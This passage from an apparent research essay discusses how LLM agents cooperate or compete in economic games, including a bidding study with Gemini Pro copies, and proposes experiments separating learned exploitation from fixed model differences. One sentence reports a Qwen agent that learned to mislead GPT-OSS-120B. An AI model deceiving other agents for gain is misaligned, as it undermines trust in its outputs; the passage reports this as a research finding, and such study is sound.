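Within a single public goods game, each defector earns 1 more per round than each contributor. But Willis and colleagues report total welfare, not the gap between users. As selfish strategies spread, fewer cooperators remain to exploit, and the population can end up poor and fairly equal. The strategies spread because users copy each other, since each strategy is fixed code that can respond to events within a game but does not learn between games.

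### Prompts can make agents cooperate

Instructions can change the outcome as much as the choice of model. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only, the copies settled at the selfish equilibrium. Two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2 each bid 0.5 and earned 0.5.

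In another prompt, the agents were told that they would all gain by lowering their bids together. They were advised to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. The agents then moved close to the best joint outcome, which gives each of them nearly 1.

In one game, one agent bid 0.1 and the other bid 0.2. The first earned about 0.57 to the other's 1.13, but kept bidding 0.1 so that the other might lower its bid to match. It wrote that it was still earning more than before. The prompt had supplied the cooperative strategy, so this is not evidence that the agents would have found it themselves.

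Yao and colleagues also inferred from the agents' reasoning that the agents tried to keep their actions similar, but stopped when this lowered their payoffs too much. If so, a strong temptation could lead to unequal outcomes even between agents that initially try to be fair.

### Separating learning from fixed differences

The Qwen agent that learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B is the only clear case here of one language model learning to exploit another. The unequal outcomes in the Diners game come mostly from differences between the models as released, and the gaps between kings and peasants come from the game's rules.

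An experiment could separate the effects of learning from fixed differences between models by comparing the same pairs before and after training. Researchers would take models A and B from different developers and pair A with a copy of itself, B with a copy of itself, and A with B. Each agent would have its own parameters and train only on its own reward. The agents would need some randomness in their choices, because identical copies might otherwise never diverge.

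If two copies of agent A earn equal payoffs before training and unequal ones after, and the copy that earns more varies between training runs, learning has created the roles. If A outearns agent B by the same amount before and after training, the difference existed before training. Running the prisoner's dilemma with both (5, 3, 1, 0) and (5, 4.5, 1, 0) would also test the first view, which predicts lasting unequal roles only with (5, 3, 1, 0).

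Two further tests that require no training would show what happens within a conversation. One is to delete the record of earlier rounds from the prompts. If the gap stayed the same, it would come from the models' habits and not from adaptation during play. The other is to replace the agents' announcements in the Diners game with random messages. If promises to order the cheap meal made Llama more likely to order it but had no effect on GPT, that would support the explanation based on announcements.
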